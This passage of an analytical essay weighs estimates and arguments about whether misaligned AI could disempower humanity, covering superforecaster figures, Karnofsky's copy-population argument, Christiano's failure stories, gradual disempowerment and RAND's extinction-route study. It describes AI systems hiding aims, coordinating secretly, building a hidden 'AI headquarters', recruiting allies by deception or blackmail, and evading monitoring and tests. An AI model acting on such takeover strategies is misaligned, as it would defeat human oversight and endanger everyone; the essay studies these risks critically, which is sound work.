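The forecasting company Good Judgment obtained a much lower figure from its "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on forecasting questions. Carlsmith describes the study in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). His employer, Open Philanthropy, funded it. The forecasters, some of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, first reviewed the report separately, using almost the same questions as the earlier reviewers. They then challenged one another on a shared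 platform, where other superforecasters added judgements, and everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023. The table gives the medians of their final forecasts.

| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% |
| Power-seeking | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
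| Total | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three premises, where their medians multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were far less worried on the last three. The biggest difference is on disempowerment, where his credence is eight times theirs.

The 5% median for the fifth premise is less firm than it looks. The six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the median forecast for the overall probability was 1%. The fifth median would have to be about 24% to give 1% with the other five unchanged. The mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, because medians for separate questions needn't multiply to the overall median. It could also mean that some forecasters didn't fully assume the earlier premises were true when they estimated later ones, which is the main worry about multi-stage estimates.

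The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being possible by 2070, but gave artificial general intelligence only a 40% chance of arriving by then. Carlsmith says the two figures are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, though he isn't sure the difference justifies so large a gap. If the forecasters applied the APS definition literally, about half the futures with APS systems would contain nothing as capable as general AI. Averaging over so many weaker systems would tend to produce a low credence in the fifth premise. The forecasters were also asked about out-of-control general AI, and they put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6% if general AI arrived by 2070. This is higher than 1%, which fits the idea that stronger systems are more dangerous, but the question also assumes that the AI arrives and allows another 130 years for a catastrophe.

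Carlsmith's post links to the forecasters' reviews but doesn't summarise their reasons on the fifth premise. The 5% could reflect an expectation that the systems would be weak, confidence that problems would be corrected, or a general reluctance to forecast unprecedented events, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. One of the AI experts gave two sets of forecasts because the definition of "strategic awareness" could be read in two ways, and Carlsmith averaged them in the public spreadsheet.

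Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat, because the written arguments hadn't moved him much and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. These are reasonable grounds for caution about the 5%, but they would apply to almost any low forecast and don't support 40%. Both the superforecasters and the earlier reviewers finished before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed, so their estimates don't reflect what those systems can do or how they behave.

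### A survey turned into distributions

Bates's essay, which concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, takes its inputs from a survey of 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk. The survey adapted Carlsmith's premises by asking about general AI instead of APS systems, assuming that someone builds it, and dropping the 2070 deadline. The average credence in the disempowerment step was 57%. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, it was 76%, which implies about 48% for the other 28 if everyone answered. This was the only step on which the experts differed substantially from the full sample.

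Bates thinks the experts are more worried because worried people are the ones who put in the time to become experts. The survey asked about more capable AI than Carlsmith did and set no time limit, which should both raise credence in the fifth premise. So the 57% doesn't show that these respondents would have rejected Carlsmith's 40% if they had answered his question.

Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%, and respondents who estimated the total directly gave 23.2% on average. Bates gets 1.6% from the same survey by treating each step as a range of possible values, a method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. A model draws a value for each step from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of risks.

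Most of the results are low because one low probability is enough to make the whole product small. For example, if a catastrophe needs three steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely, the average risk is 12.5%. Of the eight possible combinations, only the one with 90% at every step gives a risk above that average, at 73%. Four of the eight give less than 1%.

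Bates acknowledges that respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, that only some assumed no other catastrophe would happen first, and that none could give ranges for their own answers. The survey's ranges therefore come from differences between respondents. Treating those differences as a distribution of possible worlds assumes that each respondent is about equally likely to be right. A few confident sceptics produce many of the low-risk results, even if they are mistaken.

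Bates also says that the conclusion holds only under quite specific assumptions about how the steps fit together. AI capability could affect several steps at once, which is a good reason to question those assumptions. In the example, suppose that strong AI makes all three steps 90% likely and weak AI makes them all 10% likely. The risk is then either 73% or 0.1%, and the average rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. Bates recommends that funders spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and suggests the ease of alignment as the best early sign. If capability links the steps, how capable AI systems become would be another sign.

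## Arguments that AI could disempower humanity without superintelligence

Much of the dispute with Thorstad is about *b* in the formula for Carlsmith's 40%, the chance that AI would disempower humanity without being vastly superhuman. Some writers think this chance is substantial because AI systems with ordinary human abilities could outnumber people. Others think people could lose control without a takeover, if governments and companies relied on AI for so much work that they no longer needed people.

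### Takeover by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could be numerous enough to defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He recaps Bostrom's case that a system with cognitive superpowers could do this, but says the danger doesn't rely on such powers. He imagines that a company trains one system able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can do remotely from a computer. Training the system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the company can then use the same computing power to run an enormous number of copies.

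His figures start from Cotra's model, which Carlsmith also used. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 operations a second. Then the computing power used for training would pay for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 317 million copies running for a year each. Karnofsky puts this population at more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. A copy that never stops also works more than four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so headcount understates the labour available.

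Neither input is a measurement. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his training figure is ten times the computing power she expected to be available in 2036. The result depends only on the ratio between them:

| Operations to train | Operations a second to run | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^29 | 10^14 | 32 million |
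| 10^29 | 10^15 | 3.2 million |

The last row uses Cotra's central estimates of the computing power needed to run a copy and the computing power available for training in 2036, and supposes that the latter would be enough to train human-level AI. The resulting workforce is still larger than the US armed forces, but less than 0.1% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky says that using Cotra's central estimates throughout would strengthen his point, because human-level AI would then arrive later and take more computing power to train. If running a copy takes 10^15 operations per second, this is true only if training takes more than 10^31 operations. The argument is therefore strongest if training takes a very large amount of computing power, since the initial population would then be larger. Developers have also found that AI does better on hard problems when it uses more computing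 power on each answer, so a copy needs more computing power to perform at its best.

Even 317 million copies would be heavily outnumbered by humans, but Karnofsky's conclusion is about an AI population "in the same ballpark as (or larger than)" humanity's. He expects the copies to reach that size by earning money, renting more hardware and finding ways to run on less hardware. He says this could become a feedback loop with explosive growth in the number of AI systems. The loop resembles an intelligence explosion, except that it adds systems without making each one more intelligent.

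The argument also requires much broader abilities than Carlsmith's definition of an APS system does. A system that excels only at hacking and persuasion could meet that definition, but a million copies of it couldn't run laboratories or companies. Karnofsky's systems are closer to the stricter threshold that Carlsmith preferred but did not adopt.

### Coordination, secrecy and a base

Karnofsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that people consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons this might happen to later posts. He therefore gives reasons to think an attempt would succeed, but almost none to think one would happen. The argument from numbers contributes *c* × *w* to *b*, where *c* is the chance that enough systems act together against people and *w* is the chance that they win if they do. If *w* is 80%, the argument contributes 40 percentage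 points when *c* is 50%, but only 8 when *c* is 10%.

This matters for the objection that rival companies and governments would use their own AI to maintain a balance of power. He replies that if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on how the total number and resources of AI systems compare with those of humans. He suggests they could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. Email would let the systems communicate, but it wouldn't give them a common aim or a reason to trust one another. Copies of a single system might share an aim, but if each copy wanted to maximise its own reward, they could be rivals. If only half of the copies joined the attempt to disempower humanity, people would have the other half on their side.

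The systems would also have to survive being discovered, because people could then switch off or attack the data centres. Karnofsky suggests they could set up an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers, do research and build military equipment. They could recruit human allies through promises, deception or blackmail, and the allies could buy the property in their own names. They could also exploit security holes in a company's servers so that they appear to be doing profitable work while doing something else. If AI already operated many drones, the systems might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. Once they could do enough damage in retaliation, other countries might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

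Karnofsky thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of AI copies. By his figure, each copy needs 10^14 operations a second. A chip that performs 10^15, roughly the most that a high-end AI chip of the early 2020s could do, would therefore run ten copies, and a million copies would need 100,000 chips. That many chips would require a large data centre with a large electricity bill. A human ally could openly own the data centre as an ordinary business, but hiding it would be difficult, and a small hidden site would hold thousands of copies at most.

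He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to rise together. The comparison helps explain why a long quiet period might not be reassuring. But developers can copy an AI system and watch how the copies behave in thousands of staged opportunities to revolt, which governments can't do with a suspected rebel. How much such tests would reveal depends on whether the system is capable enough to tell a test from a real opportunity, not on how many AI systems there are.

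Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs very few human-level systems. Anyone with enough computing power could still create a large population of them, a situation he describes with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One system might hack into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and rent more hardware under cover of a trading business. This system would start without the advantage of numbers, so it would need either unusual skill or poor security to exploit. Karnofsky relies on poor security, which he thinks is widespread.

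### What Dung's argument requires of AI

Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and he treats numbers as one of AI's several advantages. His argument is deductively valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The right-hand column of the table lists the ability each premise involves.

| Premise | Ability involved |
|---|---|
| By 2100, humanity can build AI capable of permanently disempowering it | Enough to succeed if it tries |
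| If humanity can build such AI, someone will | Nothing further |
| If someone does, some of this AI will be misaligned | Nothing further, though Dung thinks misalignment is harder to detect in more capable systems |
| If so, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity | Enough to recognise that this would be useful and likely to work |
| If it tries, it will succeed by 2100 | Nothing beyond the first premise |

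Dung counts an AI system as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating Dung. This makes Dung's last premise almost a tautology, because his first premise already covers whether AI has the ability. Carlsmith does roughly the opposite. His first premise, Possibility, sets a low bar for capability, and most of his uncertainty about whether AI would be strong enough to disempower humanity is in his fifth. His 65% estimate for Possibility is therefore weak evidence of how likely Dung's first premise is.

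Dung distinguishes "powerful AI", which roughly matches Carlsmith's low bar, from artificial general intelligence, which surpasses people in virtually all cognitive capacities, and from superintelligence. He claims that some kinds of powerful AI would be able to disempower humanity, as would typical artificial general intelligence and virtually every superintelligence. His reasons include that AI systems don't tire, can communicate almost instantly, and could run in hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. They might also improve AI themselves, and people might give them control of infrastructure and weapons.

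These are real advantages, but Dung doesn't show that they are sufficient. It seems clear to him that general AI that can multiply and coordinate could disempower humanity, so when he discusses objections, he considers only whether people can build it. He expects they can, because AI systems have kept improving as developers make them larger, and because Cotra's model projects that the computing power available for training will grow about ten-billionfold between 2025 and 2100. Dung also argues that people dominate other mammals because of their superior cognitive abilities, a claim open to the same objections as Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees.

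Dung's premises are also in tension. He argues that someone will build dangerous AI, and that some of it will be misaligned, because algorithms spread and computing gets cheaper, which will let many states, companies and eventually small groups build it. But then each dangerous system would face many others of similar strength. A system that could have overpowered the world if it were the only one might fail against these rivals, in which case it would no longer be capable of disempowering humanity by Dung's strict definition.

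Dung considers using aligned AI as a defence, but thinks this would require alignment to be fairly easy, methods for weaker systems to work on dangerous ones, a responsible first developer, and an AI system able to stop or defeat the others. The last two conditions assume that a single developer builds dangerous systems first and must stop everyone else's. If many developers had comparable systems, some systems could check one another without any being dominant, unless most were misaligned and cooperated. So when no system is far ahead, Dung's argument, like Karnofsky's, relies heavily on coordination among AI systems.

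### Christiano's two ways of losing control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested another way for systems to act together. He expects AI to be widely used before a catastrophe, and doubts that the catastrophe will begin with a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He describes two processes that could interact.

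He calls the first "going out with a whimper". Machine learning works by trial and error, which suits goals that people can measure quickly. A system can learn this way which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. AI will therefore improve faster at raising profits than at benefiting customers, and faster at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. In this scenario, companies end up manipulating consumers and regulators, and police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints. When investors try to improve the world, their advisers mislead them into thinking they are succeeding.

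People correct these problems for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people use AI trained on measurable goals for those too. Some countries may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because many of them are getting richer.

The second process, "going out with a bang", involves systems that seek influence. Training favours systems that perform well, and these can include influence-seeking systems, because performing well helps them gain influence. Testing for good behaviour may only select systems that are good at seeming well behaved. Influence-seeking systems at first gain influence by being useful. Later, society depends so much on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war, natural disaster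 or cyberattack then causes some systems to fail. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they have more to gain from holding power after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

This helps explain the coordination that Karnofsky assumes. The systems don't have to plan a revolt together, because each responds to the same change in its circumstances, just as depositors in a bank run withdraw their money without conspiring. A revolt could also happen without visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and have the same problem when they try to respond.

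Christiano's argument requires AI to be better than people at some kinds of reasoning, but not necessarily by much. He says that attempts to suppress influence-seekers depend on knowing more than they do, and that people lose this advantage once the systems can "outthink" them. In replies to readers under the post, however, he said he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before "the singularity", and that his description of the first process was misleading about this. The period in which people can no longer steer society could look very brief to an onlooker, and he wrote that it wasn't clear anyone would care about it if, two years later, a civilisation had built a structure around the sun to capture its energy.

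Christiano also said he had tried to describe the part of the picture that would hold whatever his views on the singularity. So neither process includes a step in which AI becomes superintelligent, though he expected that step to follow soon. If it didn't come soon, people would have longer to recover, and their disempowerment would be less likely to be permanent.

In the same discussion, Shulman argued that partial control was unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to make better-aligned AI and to reverse problems such as manipulation by social media companies. People who had lost the power to reverse such problems would go on to lose nearly everything. He also complained that the post gave readers the impression that no robot armies were involved. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second process, but thought failure would come before they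 could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than to lose a war. A takeover might therefore require less military strength than Karnofsky imagines.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) leaves out influence-seeking systems and argues that incremental progress in AI could permanently disempower humanity "without any coordinated power-seeking". Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less visible, that these institutions have always needed human labour and thought to function.

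The first argument is economic. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70%. People can buy what they want mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, wages fall and companies have less reason to produce what people want. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Expecting automation can itself speed this up, because people stop learning skills that AI may soon replace.

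In the milder outcome, people stay rich by owning capital or receiving government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford even necessities.

Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to the people they govern. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Its automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders as human ones sometimes do, and could make a revolution impossible.

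Harmful ideologies have so far needed human followers, so a movement that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, select and spread most ideas, this limit weakens, and damaging ideas could change faster than people learn to resist them.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, if a government compensates people for lost wages, they become dependent on the state just as it stops needing them.

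None of this requires an AI system smarter than the smartest people. It does require AI to outcompete people, on price or quality, in "almost all societal functions", which would take a very broad range of abilities. The oil states are limited evidence that AI would disempower nearly everyone, because citizens there lose influence to other people, and the rulers still control the oil. The argument must also explain why rulers and the owners of AI companies would lose control. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI labour will probably be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee. This part of the argument comes closest to requiring superhuman ability, although speed and volume might be enough to prevent oversight.

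They recognise that people might notice what is happening and try to stop it, but they expect competition to defeat many of these attempts, because countries that limit AI would lose economic and military power to those that don't. They therefore regard measures such as taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight mostly as stopgaps.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this account of resistance inadequate. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risk worse, and depict a society that moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect, so fear of AI could produce political movements, conflicts and new laws before AI has the predicted effects. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology creates possibilities but people decide whether to pursue them.

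This is a good reason to doubt that present trends will simply continue, and a slow process gives opposition more time to form. It applies less to Christiano, who expects popular demands for reform but doubts that reformers will know what to change. Resistance could also make matters worse, for instance if a conflict between countries led both to automate their armies faster. Jedlička's examples show that societies can redirect technologies, but not how often they would succeed against competitive pressure this strong.

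Gradual disempowerment may still happen quickly. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the term "gradual" to "slow takeoff", which can mean only a few years. If disempowerment happened that fast, people might have little more time to organise than in some of the takeover scenarios.

### Which scenarios satisfy Carlsmith's premise

Carlsmith's fifth premise requires misaligned power-seeking, so power that AI systems gain as their designers intended doesn't count. Losing control of civilisation doesn't necessarily meet this condition.

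| Scenario | What the AI must be able to do | Misaligned power-seeking? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated takeover (Karnofsky) | Any remote work a person can do, in enormous numbers | Yes |
| Society steered by measured goals (Christiano) | Manage institutions better than people can, by the chosen measures | Sometimes |
| Influence-seekers after a breakdown (Christiano) | Conceal their aims and keep power once society fails | Yes |
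| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Outcompete people in almost every role | Not necessarily |

Kulveit and colleagues say that the drift away from human interests can happen even while every AI system does what its instructions specify. If a company's owners ask a system to make the company's investment decisions, the system has not gained power in an unintended way. If all the systems behaved like this, misaligned power-seeking would not have caused a trillion dollars of damage, so Carlsmith's fourth premise would be false and his argument would not reach the fifth. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems.

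Christiano's first process is a borderline case. Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise profit, and the system learns to manipulate the regulator. If nobody at the company wanted this, a badly chosen objective has led the system to gain power in an unintended way, so the case meets the definition. If the managers knew about the manipulation and approved of it, the problem is human misconduct with a powerful tool.

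Gradual disempowerment therefore can't simply be added to *b*. When the systems follow their instructions, it belongs with the routes to catastrophe outside the six premises, for which Carlsmith would have added only a percentage point or two. Someone who finds the argument convincing might add much more, but this would not show that Carlsmith's 40% for the disempowerment premise was right.

It could still raise *b* indirectly. People might first put AI in charge of companies, police forces and armies for ordinary economic reasons. If many of those systems were misaligned, they would only have to keep the power they already held, and Carlsmith's definition covers keeping power as well as gaining it. This would explain how AI could come to control most growth, one of his two conditions for a tenuous human position, without outwitting everyone. The systems would have to be broadly competent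 and hold their positions for a long time, and people would have to fail to notice or correct the misalignment for years. This scenario seems to be the most promising way to defend the fifth premise without superintelligence, since it doesn't require a secret headquarters or a war fought from a weak starting position.

### Whether millions of copies are a superintelligence

A critic might reply that a vast, fast and well-coordinated population of AI systems is itself a superintelligence. There is some support for this reply in Bostrom's 2014 book, where he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many general domains. A *quality* superintelligence is at least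 as fast as a human mind and vastly more intelligent. Bostrom adds that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

Karnofsky's copies could form a collective superintelligence even if none of them were a quality superintelligence, and they would also count as speed superintelligences if they ran fast enough. Christiano similarly said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people who delegate their work to 100 billion AI "employees" have created a collective system "much more powerful than humans", which could stop them from reversing the decision to delegate.

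It is unclear how large a population must be to qualify as a collective superintelligence. Bostrom's example of a loosely organised one is a planet with a million times as many people as Earth. Karnofsky's initial 317 million copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, and Christiano's 100 billion would be twenty times that population. Both numbers are tiny compared with Bostrom's, although copies that share information perfectly and never rest might achieve far more than the same number of people.

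Karnofsky's scenario does depend on superintelligence if the term is defined broadly enough. The definition affects how one states Thorstad's charge, but not how dangerous the copies are. Thorstad's main reasons for doubting the singularity, such as good ideas becoming harder to find, concern making AI more intelligent. Copying an existing system takes chips and electricity, which are also limited, but it doesn't take a series of discoveries about intelligence. A reader could therefore accept everything Thorstad says about self-improvement and still expect an enormous AI population.

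Karnofsky's scenario starts with human-level systems, but its later steps may require individual systems to improve beyond that level, because he expects the copies to develop advanced weapons and infiltrate computer systems worldwide against opponents who have AI of their own. Hundreds of millions of human-level researchers would presumably also try to build better AI. If they succeeded quickly, the systems that took over would be well above human level, and the scenario would be more relevant to *a*, the chance of disempowerment by vastly superhuman AI, than to *b*.

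If research had sharply diminishing returns, as Thorstad argues, the human-level stage would last longer. The copies would then have to win with abilities that their opponents' AI also had. Anyone defending a high *b* needs to show that the copies could win before becoming much more intelligent. Karnofsky lists possible methods but does not estimate how well they would work against a prepared opponent. Gradual disempowerment is less exposed to this problem because AI can displace workers without defeating anyone. The problem arises only if the people who own and command the AI try to take back control.

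### Grace's doubts about intelligence and numbers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned whether superhuman ability would lead to control in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so her doubts apply to the modest lead that matters for *b*.

One of her objections, which Carlsmith also considered, is that humanity's power comes mainly from shared knowledge rather than individual intelligence. An AI system could therefore be more intelligent than any person and still be much weaker than humanity. This counts against Dung's comparison with other mammals, but less against Karnofsky's argument, because the AI copies he describes could share anything they learned. The copies would still have to hide their discoveries from the people whose computers they were using, or humanity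 would benefit from those discoveries too.

She also suggests that people using AI tools that have no goals of their own may do about as well as AI agents. If so, agents would have a smaller advantage in a conflict, and companies would have less reason to hand decisions to them. The competitive pressure in Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be weaker as long as a person with good tools could keep up with a fully automated rival.

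Grace treats the amount of thinking that AI systems do, and how much of it serves their own goals, as empirical questions that the usual argument leaves open. A group of systems only slightly more capable in total than one brilliant scientist could not take over the world, while a group as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Karnofsky's calculation estimates the total amount of thinking but not the share that would serve the systems' own goals. If monitoring kept the 317 million AI copies in his calculation on their assigned work 99% of the time, the labour left for a takeover would be that of about 3 million copies.

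Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace that existing work already answers her counterarguments, or that the counterarguments do not apply to a slightly different version of the argument. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* goes through her objections one by one, and its author thinks superhuman AI would probably be able to overpower humanity. The objection about individual intelligence is much weaker if the argument concerns the combined labour of many systems. That version depends on how much of the labour people can keep directing. More copies make the work harder to supervise, but they also give people more AI labour to supervise it with.

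## Studies of specific routes to extinction or loss of control

Karnofsky and Dung describe advantages that AI systems would have over people, but neither works through a single attack in detail. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, tried to do this for human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarises it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

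The team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. They didn't count the collapse of society as extinction, because some people would survive it. They asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would try.

RAND's test differs from Carlsmith's fifth premise, which would be true even if people survived but permanently lost their power. His 40% estimate also requires much less than a conclusive threat. An attack with a 40% chance of success would support his estimate but might not refute RAND's hypothesis.

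### Three routes to extinction

RAND considered three ways in which AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give AI a role in launch decisions. AI could deceive the people making those decisions, for instance with false warnings of an attack. Or, if safeguards were weak, AI could gain unauthorised control through computer systems.

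Vermeer says that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer's team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. This supports Thorstad's point about nuclear arsenals and adds detail to it.

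The team was less confident about engineered pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce a population of 8 billion to 5,000, a disease could spare only one person in 1.6 million. The team thought engineered pathogens could probably be almost that lethal, so the main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves. AI would have to find and kill these people while the economy that kept its computers running was collapsing. RAND could not say whether this was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

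The third route is deliberate climate change, using industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles, but Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of the industrial gases, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it finds AI's part in it unclear. Since people already know how to make these gases, an attacker wouldn't need a scientific breakthrough, but it would have to run an enormous chemical industry without anyone noticing and stopping it.

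RAND also recognised that an attacker might combine methods. For example, a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people had survived. Judging each route separately therefore understates what AI could do by combining them, though this would also require access to more systems.

### What AI would need

Vermeer lists four things that AI would need to cause extinction, and says that the attempt would fail if any one were missing. The table sorts them by whether AI would have to exceed human ability or hold a position that people had given it, though RAND does not sort them this way.

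| Requirement | Ability beyond that of humans | Position granted by people |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No, this is a motive | No, though someone could assign the objective |
| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Only if AI must break through strong defences | Yes, if people connect AI to these systems |
| Persuading people to help, and avoiding detection | Probably, if monitoring is good and the project takes years | Partly, because people watch trusted systems less closely |
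| Surviving without human maintainers | Not necessarily, but AI needs human-level skill at a great many physical jobs | Largely, because people would first have to automate much of the economy |

An AI's ability to control physical systems depends heavily on what people choose to build. In separate work on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". An AI system could then take control of the robots by gaining access to the updates, without having to design or manufacture them itself. Good security practice could make this much harder.

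Surviving without people would be hard for an AI system, but it wouldn't require great intelligence. Power stations need repairs and chips wear out, so machines would have to mine, manufacture, transport and maintain everything the system used. They wouldn't need to do any of these jobs better than a human worker. Superhuman ability would probably help most with deception, especially on the climate route, where AI would have to hide a huge industrial project from governments with AI tools of their own. However, states have kept large weapons programmes secret for years with ordinary human abilities.

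The requirement for a hostile objective comes partly from the routes RAND chose. Vermeer thinks none of the three could cause extinction by accident. But if AI took the resources people need to live, which Bales calls incapacitation, people could die out even if no system had extinction as its goal.

### Killing everyone and controlling everyone

If misaligned power-seeking killed everyone, Carlsmith's fifth premise would be true, because humans would have no power. The premise is therefore at least as likely as extinction caused in that way. It could be much more likely, because it also covers futures in which people survive under AI control.

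In some ways those futures are easier for AI to bring about, because two of RAND's main obstacles, scattered survivors and the loss of human maintainers, matter much less. The premise concerns *nearly* all of humanity, so AI could ignore an isolated island or mountain community. It could also keep paying or forcing people to maintain its power stations, so it would not have to survive without them from the start.

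The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, makes a similar argument in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that AI could gain control with far less killing than extinction requires, and could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone. It notes that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people.

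The Rotterdam example is better evidence about gaining control than about keeping it. The occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany, whereas Carlsmith's premise requires a permanent loss of power. The bombing alone also didn't secure the surrender, since Germany already had an army fighting in the Netherlands.

Permanence makes control harder than extinction in one respect. Extinction has to happen only once, while control can fail in any year. If people have a constant chance *h* of regaining power each year, the probability that AI still has control after *T* years is

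(1 − *h*)^*T*.

With *h* at 1%, AI has a 37% chance of keeping control for a century and a 0.004% chance of keeping it for a thousand years. For humans to lose control permanently, *h* has to fall towards zero. It might well fall as AI improved its surveillance and people forgot how to run things themselves. But people who maintain the power stations can go on strike or sabotage them, so AI would probably have to automate their work eventually. AI could then still have to meet RAND's requirement of surviving without human maintainers, but later, when it had more time and resources.

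AI systems could therefore gain temporary control while still too weak, or too dependent on people, to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who defends the fifth premise assuming only modestly capable AI has to explain how temporary control would become permanent.

### What an unsuccessful search can show

The Observatory also objects to RAND's method, arguing that advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and that the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves. Their failure to find a route certain to cause extinction might only show that people can't think of one.

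Bayes' rule makes this objection more precise. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a workable route exists, and *v* the chance that the researchers would find it if it did. If they find nothing, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *pv*).

Suppose *p*, the probability that a route exists, is 30%. If the researchers had a 60% chance of finding an existing route, an unsuccessful search lowers *p* to about 15%. If they had only a 10% chance, it lowers *p* to 28%. These figures are invented. RAND's search was partly successful, since two of its three routes remained possible, so the formula applies best to its negative finding on nuclear weapons.

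The objection thus succeeds when *v* is low. The Observatory thinks *v* is low because AI would be vastly more intelligent than the researchers, which is an appeal to superintelligence. This helps to defend a high *a*, the chance of disempowerment by vastly superhuman systems, but does little to support a high *b*, the chance with weaker ones, because a system with roughly human abilities would mostly have to use routes that capable people could also discover. Someone who says that Carlsmith's premise doesn't need superintelligence therefore can't answer every failed search for a route by saying that AI would think of something no human could.

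Three researchers can overlook a route that millions of copies of a human-level AI would find, because the copies could spend far longer looking. But people with similar AI could also search and prepare defences against what they found.

One commenter on the Observatory's post asked for an example of a strategy that RAND had missed, and argued that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools. The reply was that AI in control of a population could order some people to kill others, or have a few of them build weapons under a false pretext. These strategies are plausible once AI has control, and they don't require superhuman intelligence, but they don't show how AI would gain that control.

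### Spreading outside human control

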